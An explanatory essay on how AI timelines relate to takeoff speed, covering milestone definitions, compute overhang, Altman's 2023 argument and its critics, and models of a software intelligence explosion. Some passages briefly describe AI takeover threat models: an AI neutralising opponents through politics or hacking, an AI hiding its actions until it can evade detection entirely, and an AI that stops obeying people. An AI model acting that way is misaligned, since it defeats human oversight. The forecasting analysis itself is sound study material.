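# AI timelines and takeoff speed: how they are linked and what their combinations imply

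## What timelines and takeoff speed measure, and three ways they can be linked

An AI timeline is a forecast of how long artificial intelligence will take to reach a given level of ability. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to ability far beyond any human's. Forecasters often call the first of these levels artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less all the thinking work people do, and the second superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at nearly all of that work. Someone who predicts at the end of 2026 that AGI will come at the end of 2030 and superintelligence a year later has a four-year timeline to AGI and expects a one-year takeoff.

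An AI timeline is an estimate of how long governments, companies and researchers have to prepare for very capable AI, and takeoff speed determines how long they will have to react once it exists. Forecasters have argued about both for more than a decade, and they also disagree about how the two are connected. Some think an early AGI would leave the world years to adjust, while others take it as a sign that everything afterwards will happen very fast. Some of this disagreement is really about how AI works, and some arises because people are measuring different intervals.

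### Where the clock starts and stops

Takeoff speed is classically defined as the time from AGI to superintelligence, a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, calls both terms "very slippery", and forecasters who want numbers have had to pick more exact terms.

The same beliefs about AI progress can give quite different takeoff lengths, depending on which interval is measured. Tom Davidson modeled takeoff in *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, a 2023 report published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Davidson measured takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. The median estimate for that interval was 3 years. It was 5 years for tasks in software and hardware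 research alone, partly because AI may take over much of that research before it can do a fifth of the work in the wider economy. For Bostrom's interval, from AGI to superintelligence, Davidson's best guess was less than a year.

More recent forecasts use a series of milestones. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines an Automated Coder as AI that can replace a lab's whole coding staff, and a Superhuman AI Researcher as AI that can also replace its human researchers. Top-Expert-Dominating AI matches or beats the top human experts at nearly every kind of cognitive work. Superintelligence beats the best humans by twice the margin by which they beat the median professional. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 60% chance that going from Automated Coder to superintelligence would take less than three years. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts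 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures takeoff from the Superhuman AI Researcher. Comparing the two groups' takeoff estimates therefore requires accounting for the time between Automated Coder and Superhuman AI Researcher.

Timelines are just as sensitive to how the milestone is defined. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics that gave median dates 69 years apart for two milestones that sound nearly the same to most readers: 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation.

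A takeoff is fast if it lasts months or less and gradual if it lasts years. It is continuous if ability rises without large jumps, so a takeoff can be both continuous and fast. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where any point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away, but skiing down would still be dangerous. A smooth rise in ability can also have abrupt effects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, made this point in a 2021 debate with Christiano, using the example of the first nuclear pile, which was almost critical an hour before it went critical but did nothing remarkable at that stage.

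### Three yardsticks for takeoff

Milestones like the ones above are attractive mainly because they measure AI ability directly, but they are hard to observe. Davidson weights each task by the wages people earned doing it, which in theory yields a percentage, but admits in the full *Takeoff speeds report* that nobody can yet measure most of these quantities in a straightforward way. The superintelligence milestone, with its doubled margin over the best humans, would be even harder to check.

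Economic output is easier to measure, since statisticians already track it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the best-known test in a 2018 essay. Takeoff counts as "slow" if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows by roughly 3% a year, doubling in a little over two decades. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. The test is whether the world gets a few years of extraordinary but survivable growth before growth becomes far faster. Nobody can settle this until the one-year doubling arrives, so the test is of limited use as a warning.

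Davidson expresses the same idea as the ratio of one doubling time to the next. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson treats ratios of 4 or more as a fast takeoff and ratios of 2 or less as a "slow" one. Between 1100 and 1913 the ratios were mostly between 2 and 3, and even the Industrial Revolution was not a fast takeoff by this measure. Since 1913 the ratios have stayed below 2.

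Economic output is a flawed measure because it can lag far behind AI's abilities or never reflect them. Production also requires physical inputs, such as bricks for houses and machines for factories. In Davidson's growth model, an unlimited supply of cognitive labor raises output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed. Rules and habits cause further delay. Yudkowsky noted that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy took up the rest of the time. He expected world economic growth to stay near 5% a year until a superintelligent AI killed everyone.

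Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project presses a related objection, which Davidson's report acknowledges. Kokotajlo thinks the most important event is the point of no return, when people lose most of their power to reduce the risk from AI. Capable AI could cause both faster growth and a point of no return, and the point of no return could come first. An AI too expensive to run across the economy might still be good enough at politics or hacking to neutralise its opponents. Kokotajlo compares this to European colonial expansion, much of which happened before world growth visibly accelerated. Christiano replied that growth in the leading countries was already unusual by 1700, which weakens the parallel. The general objection still holds, because output is a poor guide to how dangerous AI has become, even though it is a fair guide to how much AI has changed ordinary life.

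Davidson distinguishes a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact. Impact can take off more slowly or more quickly than capabilities. Regulation might restrict the use of very capable AI so that its effects spread over decades. Or it might keep AI out of the economy altogether until a system that no longer obeys people gets past the barriers, and the impact then comes all at once.

Cotra's 2026 yardstick is the speed of progress in physical technology. One "year of progress" is the average amount by which human scientists and engineers have improved batteries, materials, robots, spacecraft and similar things per calendar year over roughly the past 20 years. Cotra then asks how many years of progress each calendar year would bring if, in 2028, AI could do all the intellectual work in those fields.

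Cotra describes three views. On the fast view, AI that improves AI becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology barely advances. Centuries' worth of inventions then follow in months, weeks or even days. On the second view, usually called "slow takeoff", AI also accelerates its own improvement, but only once machines have taken over physical work too, including chipmaking. This takes longer and affects the physical world earlier, and the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. On the third view, which Cotra attributes to most people who doubt that AI threatens human survival, automated science will speed research up modestly or merely stop it from slowing down, so there would be no takeoff.

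This yardstick captures what a lead in AI would be worth, since centuries of progress in a few months would include centuries of progress in weapons. But no official statistics measure it, and experts could easily disagree about how many "years" a new battery represents. It also shows how much a takeoff's shape depends on what one plots. In a footnote to the Planned Obsolescence essay, Cotra observes that a graph of AI's cognitive ability in the fast scenario would climb rapidly but smoothly from 2026 through 2029. The graph of physical technology for the same scenario stays nearly flat and then shoots up.

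### How a definition can create a correlation

Cotra also points out that people with the shortest timelines to AGI, a year or two, tend to use the term for a less capable kind of AI. This weaker definition makes their AGI date earlier. It also makes their takeoff longer, because more of the progress toward superintelligence happens after AGI.

Suppose two forecasters both expect AI to automate all coding by the end of 2028, automate all cognitive work by the end of 2031, and reach superintelligence a year later. They are asked at the end of 2026 for their AGI timelines and takeoff lengths. One uses "AGI" to mean automated coding and reports a timeline of two years and a takeoff of four. The other uses it to mean the automation of all cognitive work and reports a timeline of five years and a takeoff of one. A looser definition shortens the timeline and lengthens the takeoff by the same amount,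 so a poll of people who differed only in their definitions would show shorter timelines going with more gradual takeoffs.

Asking everyone about the same named milestones removes this effect, but it would not remove all the disagreement. Someone who thinks automated science will barely change the pace of invention expects a different future from the one in Cotra's fast view, regardless of how either defines AGI.

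### When "slow" means sooner

The word "slow" is also confusing. In the 2018 essay, Christiano argued that under a "slow" takeoff AI would have "a larger impact on the world, sooner". This makes sense if superintelligence arrives on the same date either way, say in 2035. With an abrupt takeoff, 2034 looks much like an ordinary year. With a gradual one, AI has been transforming the economy since about 2030, so it has had a larger effect at every date before 2035.

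Yudkowsky objected that the date of superintelligence isn't fixed. People who expect a gradual takeoff usually expect superintelligence later than people who expect a fast one, so they expect AI's large impacts later too. Both he and Christiano were right, because Christiano was measuring how long before superintelligence the large impacts would come, while Yudkowsky was measuring how long after 2021 they would come.

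A gradual takeoff could also bring superintelligence sooner, because if developers use weaker AI systems for AI research early, those systems speed up the arrival of stronger ones. For this reason, the LessWrong writer Raemon, in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024), weakly expects a smooth takeoff to finish at an earlier date, and asks people to say "smooth" and "sharp" instead of "slow" and "fast". Davidson likewise writes that if the difficulty of training AGI stays fixed, a faster takeoff means a longer wait for AGI, because earlier systems did less to help.

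Yet Davidson also finds that if AGI is easier to develop, it comes earlier and takeoff is faster. The two findings link timelines and takeoff speed in opposite directions, but they are compatible because the first holds the difficulty of AGI fixed and the second varies it. Much confusion about timelines and takeoff comes from not specifying whether difficulty is held fixed.

### Effective compute and overhang

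Compute is the amount of calculation used to train an AI system, counted in single arithmetic steps called FLOP. Better algorithms get more out of each FLOP, so Davidson multiplies compute by software efficiency to get effective compute. For example, one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. The effective compute of the largest training run is the product of three factors: the money spent, the FLOP each dollar buys, and the efficiency of the software. A lab that spends three times as much, on chips that provide twice as many FLOP per dollar, with algorithms five times as efficient, has thirty times the effective compute. That is about one and a half orders of magnitude (OOM), where one OOM is a factor of ten.

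Overhang is room for rapid improvement that already exists when takeoff starts. Hardware is the simplest example. If the largest training run uses only a small share of the world's AI chips, a developer with enough money can quickly start using a much larger share, without waiting for new factories or better chips. In a simple calculation that leaves out any help from AI itself, Davidson estimates that the effective compute of the largest run grows about fivefold a year while that share can still rise, and about two and a half times a year once it cannot.

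Money that investors have not yet committed can also be an overhang, and so can software gains that nobody has found or put to use. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, uses "scaffolding overhang" in this last sense. The group found more untapped usefulness than it had expected in scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets a model work through a long task. In every case, developers must be able to use the resource quickly, so chips scattered among owners who will not sell or rent them add little. Whether a pause in AI development would enlarge the overhang depends on what the pause stops.

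### Three claims that sound alike

The claim that short timelines go with fast takeoff can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The link can be a correlation across possible worlds, meaning the different ways the facts about AI might turn out. Nobody knows how hard AGI is to build. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research group Forethought, argues that if improvements are difficult and expensive, AGI will come late and progress beyond it will probably be slow too. Cotra agrees that a more gradual takeoff probably comes with a longer wait for fully automated science. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023), by Rose Hadshar and Alex Lintz, takes the opposite view that a "slow, continuous takeoff" is more likely if timelines are short. These are all claims about the same kind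 of correlation, though they disagree about its direction. Anyone who accepts one of them can treat an early AGI as evidence about how fast takeoff will be.

A link between timelines and takeoff speed can also be a claim about forecasters. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed several groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, asking how likely superintelligence would be within 30 years of AI that matches humans in most professions. The median answer was 90% among people from a conference on AGI and 50% among the most cited AI researchers. For superintelligence within two years, the medians were 15% and 5%. Differences in training, temperament or interpretation of the question could produce such gaps, as could people's choice of which conference to attend. On his website, Reducing Suffering, the researcher Brian Tomasik compares people's views on takeoff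 with the years they have worked in commercial software. A pattern there may help a reader decide whom to trust, even though it wouldn't show that such experience affects takeoff itself.

The link can also be causal, meaning that an action that brings AGI forward or delays it will thereby make takeoff shorter or longer. A government considering whether to slow AI down needs this kind of claim. Hadshar and Lintz distinguish it from their claim about possible worlds. They also argue that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so it is worth giving up some time before takeoff to gain some during it. That requires an action that converts one into the other, and a correlation across possible worlds doesn't show that any action would.

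An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose only two worlds are possible, and they are equally likely. In the easy world, AGI arrives in 3 years and takeoff lasts 1 year. In the hard world, AGI arrives in 15 years and takeoff lasts 5 years.

| | Easy world | Hard world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI arrives | Year 3 | Year 15 |
| Takeoff lasts | 1 year | 5 years |
| Superintelligence arrives | Year 4 | Year 20 |
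| AGI arrives after a two-year delay | Year 5 | Year 17 |
| Takeoff after a two-year delay | Unknown | Unknown |

At the start, the expected takeoff is 3 years. If AGI arrives in year 3, the world must be the easy one, and the expected takeoff drops to 1 year. If year 3 passes without AGI and nobody has interfered, the world must be the hard one, and the expected takeoff rises to 5 years. In this case, early arrival is strong evidence of a faster takeoff, and someone deciding how to prepare should take it into account.

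Now suppose that governments impose a two-year delay. This postpones AGI but does not lengthen takeoff, because it does not make AGI any harder to build. In the table, AGI comes 12 years later in one world than in the other and takeoff lasts 4 years longer, or four extra months of takeoff for each year of later arrival. Applying that ratio to the two-year delay would give eight extra months of takeoff, but the ratio does not apply here because the greater difficulty of building AGI caused both the later arrival and the longer takeoff.

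How long takeoff lasts in the easy world depends on details the table leaves out. If the delay freezes everything, including chip factories and algorithm research, takeoff still lasts 1 year but begins in year 5. If the factories keep running and the chips pile up, takeoff might last six months. If governments keep some limits in force after AGI arrives, it might last three years. All three outcomes fit the same correlation between worlds. An observer who knows about the delay and sees AGI appear in year 5 should still conclude that they are in the easy world.

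## The case that an early arrival makes takeoff gradual

OpenAI's February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, sorts possible futures into four by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether the takeoff after it is slow or fast. Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". He also gave reasons to expect the two to go together. If AGI came soon, there would be "less of a compute overhang", and developers would probably find it easier to coordinate. A slower takeoff would then give developers more time to learn by experiment how to make AI safe, and everyone else more time to adapt. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, by Hadshar and Lintz, quotes this passage and reconstructs the argument behind it.

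The rest of the essay was more guarded. OpenAI expected even a transition that started slowly to happen "pretty quickly in the final stages", and said that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased training compute.

Hadshar and Lintz, who never worked at OpenAI and don't fully accept the conclusion, tried to write a version of the argument that Altman would recognise as his own. They think a gradual, continuous takeoff is safer because governments and researchers can react to dangers as they appear, and because developers can use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, which works better when the gap between generations is small. They also grant that a late AGI followed by an equally gradual takeoff would be safer still, since it would allow more years of preparation without any drawback. The case for an early AGI therefore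 depends on whether arriving early makes a gradual takeoff more likely.

### Spare compute and unspent money

Suppose the first AGI needs almost every chip its developer can get. The developer would have to wait for factories to produce more chips before making it ten times bigger or running ten times as many copies, and that could take years. If the same AGI came a decade later, when chips were far cheaper and more plentiful, its developer might be able to scale it up tenfold within weeks.

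Hadshar and Lintz say only that the overhang is plausibly smaller now than it will be later. It could grow because of better computing technology, a sudden rise in the money available for chips, or a ban on large training runs while chip production continues.

The problem with this argument is that developers in early 2023 could still have spent much more on training. If they had built an AGI then, investors and governments would have had strong reason to pay for a much larger one once they saw what it could do. An early AGI therefore comes with a larger overhang of unspent money, which is the opposite of what Altman wrote.

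At first, though, that money can only buy or rent chips that already exist. A developer using 1% of the world's suitable chips could in principle increase its share a hundredfold by outbidding everyone else, while one using half of them could only double its share before it had to wait for more chips to be made.

The size of the overhang therefore depends on how close spending is to its limit when AGI arrives, and the date alone is a poor guide to that. Spending takes years to get near the limit, so a later arrival during that period leaves a smaller overhang. After that, further delay adds little overhang if developers keep buying and using the chips that factories make, but it adds a lot if chips get cheaper while something holds developers back.

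Altman's argument is therefore strongest if people more or less know how to build AGI and choose to wait. It is much weaker if AGI comes late because it is hard to build, and researchers spend the extra years, and all the chips they can afford, working out how. An exception is if only one or two crucial insights are missing, because computing power could then outgrow what AGI needs until someone finds them.

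### A few fairly cautious labs

Coordination could lengthen takeoff more directly. Altman and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* that developers could agree to cap how much the most advanced AI improves each year. Hadshar and Lintz thought such agreements would be easier to reach in 2023 than later. Only a handful of companies, all Western, were building the most advanced models, and most of them accepted that AI could be dangerous and supported safety research. That could change if rivals caught up or staff left to found new labs. Training also took so much compute that it was obvious who was doing it, though this might not last.

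These conditions only help if the labs use them. Critics said in 2023 that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had shortened timelines and also made coordination harder by speeding up the race between companies. OpenAI's defenders pointed out that the company had delayed the release of GPT-4. The worry about Chinese competitors matters a good deal if the alternative to an early AGI is one in 30 years, and much less if the alternative is 10 years away.

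A commenter on Hadshar and Lintz's article raised a more basic objection, that takeoff speed is mostly a property of the technology and no company can simply choose it. The person who replied accepted this, and added that the leading companies probably have more direct control over when AGI arrives than over how fast takeoff is. That is a problem for the argument, because the companies would be changing the date in the hope of changing takeoff speed, which they probably control less directly.

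Another commenter treated the choice as a bet between two equally likely worlds and invented odds of human survival for each. In one, the technology allows a fast takeoff and making AI safe is hard, so humanity has a 1% chance of surviving if companies hold back and no chance if they accelerate. In the other, overhangs largely determine how takeoff goes and making AI safe is only tricky, so accelerating raises the chance from 5% to 50%.

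| | Companies hold back | Companies accelerate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast takeoff, safety hard | 1% | 0% |
| Overhangs matter, safety tricky | 5% | 50% |
| Average | 3% | 25% |

Accelerating does much better in this example, but nearly all of its advantage is due to the increase from 5% to 50%. Someone who doubts that acceleration reduces the overhang has no reason to accept that increase, so the result depends mostly on the assumption in dispute.

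### Trading time now for time during takeoff

Hadshar and Lintz value time during takeoff above time before it because safety researchers could experiment on very powerful systems, governments tend to regulate in response to past events, and people would learn to live with AI by using it. For similar reasons, Hadshar and Lintz suggest that releasing a powerful model may be safer than withholding it. If a lab holds one back, someone else may release a similar model later, and the public then faces a bigger jump in ability.

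Christiano put rough numbers on this trade in 2023. He thought that making today's AI a year more advanced might bring later milestones forward by only half a year, because raising investment, improving chips, training researchers and building products would still take time. Hurrying would then give up a year now to gain an extra half year later, which breaks even if later years are worth twice as much. More generally, if giving up a year now adds *x* years later, hurrying is worthwhile when a later year is worth more than 1/*x* years now.

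Christiano thought most of the AI safety community's work was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to the danger, though he put the average gap lower. Although this seems to favor faster AI progress, he judged that faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. The two views are consistent if, as AGI gets closer, the present year is becoming one of the late years when safety work is more valuable.

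The value of *x* is a guess. One researcher looked at past advances in AI and other technologies and found that a large advance seemed to have no effect on the rate of progress afterwards. If that is right, *x* is close to zero and hurrying just makes everything happen earlier. But the work was preliminary, with a small dataset and no rigorous statistics.

It also matters when progress speeds up. In 2023, some AI safety researchers agreed that "short timelines and slow takeoff" was the safest combination but still wanted to slow down immediately. They reasoned that more investment in AI in 2015 might have smoothed takeoff by using up cheap compute sooner, but that language models had since become good enough for useful safety experiments. On this view, takeoff had already begun, so slowing down would lengthen it, as Altman wanted. Some safety research also has to proceed one result at a time,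 so hiring more people later can't fully make up for lost years.

Someone can therefore think that early progress in AI was helpful and that the same progress now would be harmful. Slowing AI down just before it becomes dangerous probably improves safety more than slowing it down by the same amount years earlier. The terms "shorter timelines" and "slower takeoff" are too coarse to capture this difference.

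### Weaker AI comes first

In a 2018 essay, Christiano gave a different reason to expect early signs of AI. A worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and an AI slightly worse than AGI would have almost as large an effect as AGI. So AI should already matter a great deal before anyone builds one that transforms the world. If he is right, we should expect useful but flawed AI systems on a continuous path to AGI. He thought this pattern had held very well in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

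Christiano thought the best argument against this was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Their brains are similar, yet only humans build power stations. If an AI just short of AGI were like a chimpanzee, it would have little use, and the arrival of AGI would look sudden. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science. Developers do try to make AI useful, so its usefulness should rise more steadily.

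In the 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky replied that an earlier system can have 95% of the technology without having even 10% of the impact. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, contained few ideas that were new to AI research, but it still broke the trend in Go ability. Yudkowsky asked where to find the earlier company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. He also thought that thresholds would matter, because an AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing has a reason to wait until it is certain it can hide everything before it acts. He argued that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small change to an ape's brain was enough to open up a huge range of new skills.

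These examples show that jumps can happen but not how common they are. The research group AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate would have produced the same improvement. Its paper *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts the base rate of large jumps across all technologies as extremely low and finds no convincing argument that AI will be different, though it treats the question as open. A continuous rise in ability is therefore more likely. This gives much less reason to rule out sudden effects, since Yudkowsky's point about thresholds holds even when ability rises smoothly.

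### A continuous takeoff can still be short

Continuity is also weak evidence of how long takeoff lasts. Suppose that some measure of AI's ability doubles in 12 months, and that each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Five doublings take a little over 23 months, and the last takes about three weeks. If every doubling took 12 months instead, five would take five years. Both paths are continuous, and someone who had seen only the first doubling would have little basis for telling which one AI was on.

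A steady rise can look even more sudden when it is measured by economic output. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into an AI-driven part and the rest. Suppose the AI part starts at 1% of the economy and doubles every year, while the rest grows by 3% a year. After four years the AI part is 16 times as large, but total output has risen by only about 27%, and annual growth is still below 10%. People watching total output would notice little unusual until AI made up a large share of it.

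Visible early progress is therefore evidence for Christiano's view that AI will advance continuously, but it doesn't by itself show that takeoff would last years if AGI arrived early. A takeoff that long would require something to keep the later stages from speeding up too much, such as a shortage of chips or a working agreement among the labs.

### Altman's plan to build more chips

In February 2024, a year after the essay, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion to make more chips. Critics thought this contradicted his argument about overhang. If scarce chips keep takeoff gradual, making them plentiful would bring AGI forward and also make takeoff faster. Some suspected that the argument had been a rationalization for what OpenAI wanted to do anyway.

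Altman's defenders answered that the danger comes from chips piling up unused. One of them imagined that investors ignored AI for 20 years while the price of computing halved about every two and a half years. By then, computing that once cost $7 trillion would cost about $27 billion, and the first developer to take AI seriously could build something enormous almost at once. If developers instead used every chip as soon as it was made, they would discover problems step by step. The same defender, who worked on AI hardware, added that chips designed for today's models might be unable to run a very different and more dangerous kind of AI.

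The critics replied that factories will make whatever chips sell best, and that more factories would make flexible chips cheaper too. Chips in constant use can also be part of an overhang if a lab can move them from serving customers to AI research for a rapid scale-up.

Another defense was that advancing every technology at once makes takeoff safer because it leaves fewer easy gains for AGI to exploit. Critics offered two thought experiments to show why this can't be true in general. If the next century's technical progress all happened tonight, AGI would exist tomorrow after a takeoff lasting a single day. If everyone on Earth slept for 20 years and then picked up where they left off, AGI would arrive 20 years later and takeoff would be as long as before.

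Speeding up AI progress can make takeoff more gradual only if it leaves some bottleneck in place. Many people who expect AGI to come from scaling up present methods think that bottleneck is largely chips, in which case chip production is the last thing that someone who wants a gradual takeoff should accelerate. The critics had the stronger argument in this dispute, at least for anyone who accepts Altman's original point about overhang.

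OpenAI went on to expand its computing supply anyway. By October 2025, when Stratechery published *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, OpenAI had announced a very large buildout with partners including Nvidia, AMD, Samsung and Oracle.

### Altman's later view

By February 2026, Altman expected both an early AGI and a faster takeoff. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026) covers his appearance at Express Adda, a public conversation in New Delhi held alongside the India AI Impact Summit. He said there, "It's going to be a faster takeoff than I originally thought" (at 38:45 in the recording, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*). At the summit itself, he said that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, according to Outlook Business' *More of the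 world's intellectual capacity could reside in data centres*.

Altman said something similar in April. In OpenAI's *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026), he says that progress is still accelerating and "we are very close now", though he allows that OpenAI may be wrong or that progress may stall. He adds that the public and its leaders tend to make better decisions when they have longer to debate them. If takeoff is faster, more of that debate has to happen before it starts, so the time before takeoff is more valuable than the 2023 argument suggested.

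Altman didn't say how long he used to expect takeoff to last, or how long he expects now, so he may still expect it to take years. One executive's change of mind is also weak evidence about AI. But it does count against the 2023 argument as a forecast, since Altman had expected short timelines to make a slower takeoff more likely.

One likely reason for the change is that AI was already helping to build AI. According to The Decoder, Altman said in New Delhi that OpenAI's internal technology had sped up its work so much that AGI was "pretty close". The 2023 essay had mentioned that AI might accelerate its own progress, but it linked an early AGI to a gradual takeoff because spare compute would be limited and labs could coordinate more easily.

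## The case that an early arrival makes takeoff fast

People who expect an early AGI to bring a fast takeoff argue mainly that AI will speed up its own development. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, since designing machines is intellectual work, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The modern version is mostly about software, because developers can improve it without waiting for new chips.

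### How the software loop works

AI researchers think of a change to how a model learns or works, write the code, run an experiment, interpret the result and decide what to try next. AI takes over the coding first, partly because checking whether a program works is quick. Later it also chooses the experiments and interprets the results. Finally it does everything the human researchers do, and each better model then speeds up all the work on the next one.

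Automating the last part of AI research speeds it up the most. Suppose coding takes half of a lab's research time. An AI that codes instantly can at most double the pace of research, because people still do the other half at the old speed. An AI that does 90% of the work instantly can raise the pace at most tenfold. Once AI does all of the work, human speed no longer limits the pace, though chip supply and the length of experiments still do.

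Full automation would also make the research workforce much larger. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, AI models used about half a million tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. On those figures, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while leading AI companies now employ thousands.

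That estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert will cost about as much to run as today's models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, allows that the first such AI might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect costs to fall soon afterwards. They estimate that AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months, and guess that the doubling time might shorten to a month or two after full automation.

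### When each doubling is shorter than the last

Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the two researchers need three months and the four that follow need four and a half, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. As long as each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, it takes three quarters as long as the last.

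Returns to research, or r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Let A stand for software efficiency and R for all the research done so far, in units that make both equal to 1 at the start. Then:

A = R^r

Doubling A therefore means multiplying R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the efficiency of the software also doubles the number of AI researchers. The time needed for each doubling, divided by the time needed for the previous one, is the doubling ratio b:

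b = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, then b is below 1 and progress accelerates. If r is 1, every doubling takes equally long. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. The table shows how long five doublings, a 32-fold gain in efficiency, would take if the first took six months.

| Returns to research (r) | Doubling ratio (b) | Time for five doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
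| 0.4 | 2.83 | 49 years |
| 0.79 | 1.2 | 45 months |
| 1 | 1 | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 24 months |
| 2.06 | 0.7 | 17 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 14 months |

The differences grow after the fifth doubling. The next five doublings take more than nine years with b at 1.2, but less than three months with b at 0.7. At 0.7, the equations imply infinitely many doublings within 20 months of the start, though real software would reach some physical limit first.

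### Why the loop favors early dates

These equations do not include a date. If r is above 1, software progress accelerates after full automation, whether that happens in 2028 or 2048. Linking an early arrival to a fast takeoff therefore requires a further argument.

One such argument comes from *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and the philosopher Will MacAskill. AI could improve AI software, design better chips, or expand chip production. Improving software is fastest, because a lab can put a better model to work on research almost immediately. A better chip design has to wait for manufacturing, and expanding production means building and equipping factories. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord writes that an AI might redesign its own scaffolding in seconds, while a better training method takes months and a successor to today's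 most advanced chipmaking technology might take decades.

The fastest loop is also likely to be the first that AI can run by itself. Software research happens on computers and often has clear measures of success. Chan and colleagues think AI companies may well automate AI research before most other work, because the companies understand it unusually well and would gain a large advantage by automating it. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, Forethought expects software to largely drive any intelligence explosion, while most governments and industries still make limited use of AI. A later explosion is more likely to depend mainly on chip production, which would make it slower.

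This argument is stronger for the date of superintelligence than for the date when AI research is fully automated. A lab that fully automates AI research can start the software loop at that point, whether the year is 2027 or 2045. The order of the three loops makes a late takeoff slow mainly if the software loop has already fizzled out and further progress has to wait for chips.

High returns to research (a high r) could link even that earlier milestone to a fast takeoff. AI helps with research well before it can do all of it. If r is high, this help brings full automation sooner, and progress is also faster afterwards. Someone who becomes more confident that r is high should therefore expect both an earlier arrival and a faster takeoff.

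An early AGI would also arrive with more unspent money available, but this is a weaker reason to expect a fast takeoff. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, describes a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run but can do a knowledge worker's job. The chip might earn $20 or even $200 an hour, which would give investors reason to put trillions of dollars into chip production. But in a takeoff lasting 17 months, few new factories would open in time to make much difference.

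An early arrival also means starting with fewer chips, which was one of Altman's reasons for expecting a gradual takeoff. Annual production of AI chips has been doubling roughly every year, so if AI arrived three years earlier, production would be about an eighth as large. AI companies also have less and less room to raise spending, since they already invest a larger share of US output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program combined, according to Chan and colleagues. Spending could therefore make takeoff faster or slower, and the case for a fast takeoff depends mainly on software.

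### How large a software explosion might be

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden ran many simulations with different values for three unknowns: how much full automation would speed up research at first, how large r is, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Their values for r ranged from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They estimated about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These are years of overall AI progress at recent rates, including the gains from more compute, whereas Cotra's "years of progress" measure physical technology.

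As the table above shows, an r at the low end of this range would slow takeoff much more than one at the high end would speed it up. Raising r from the median to 3.6 cuts the time for five doublings from 24 months to 14, while lowering it to 0.4 stretches the time to 49 years.

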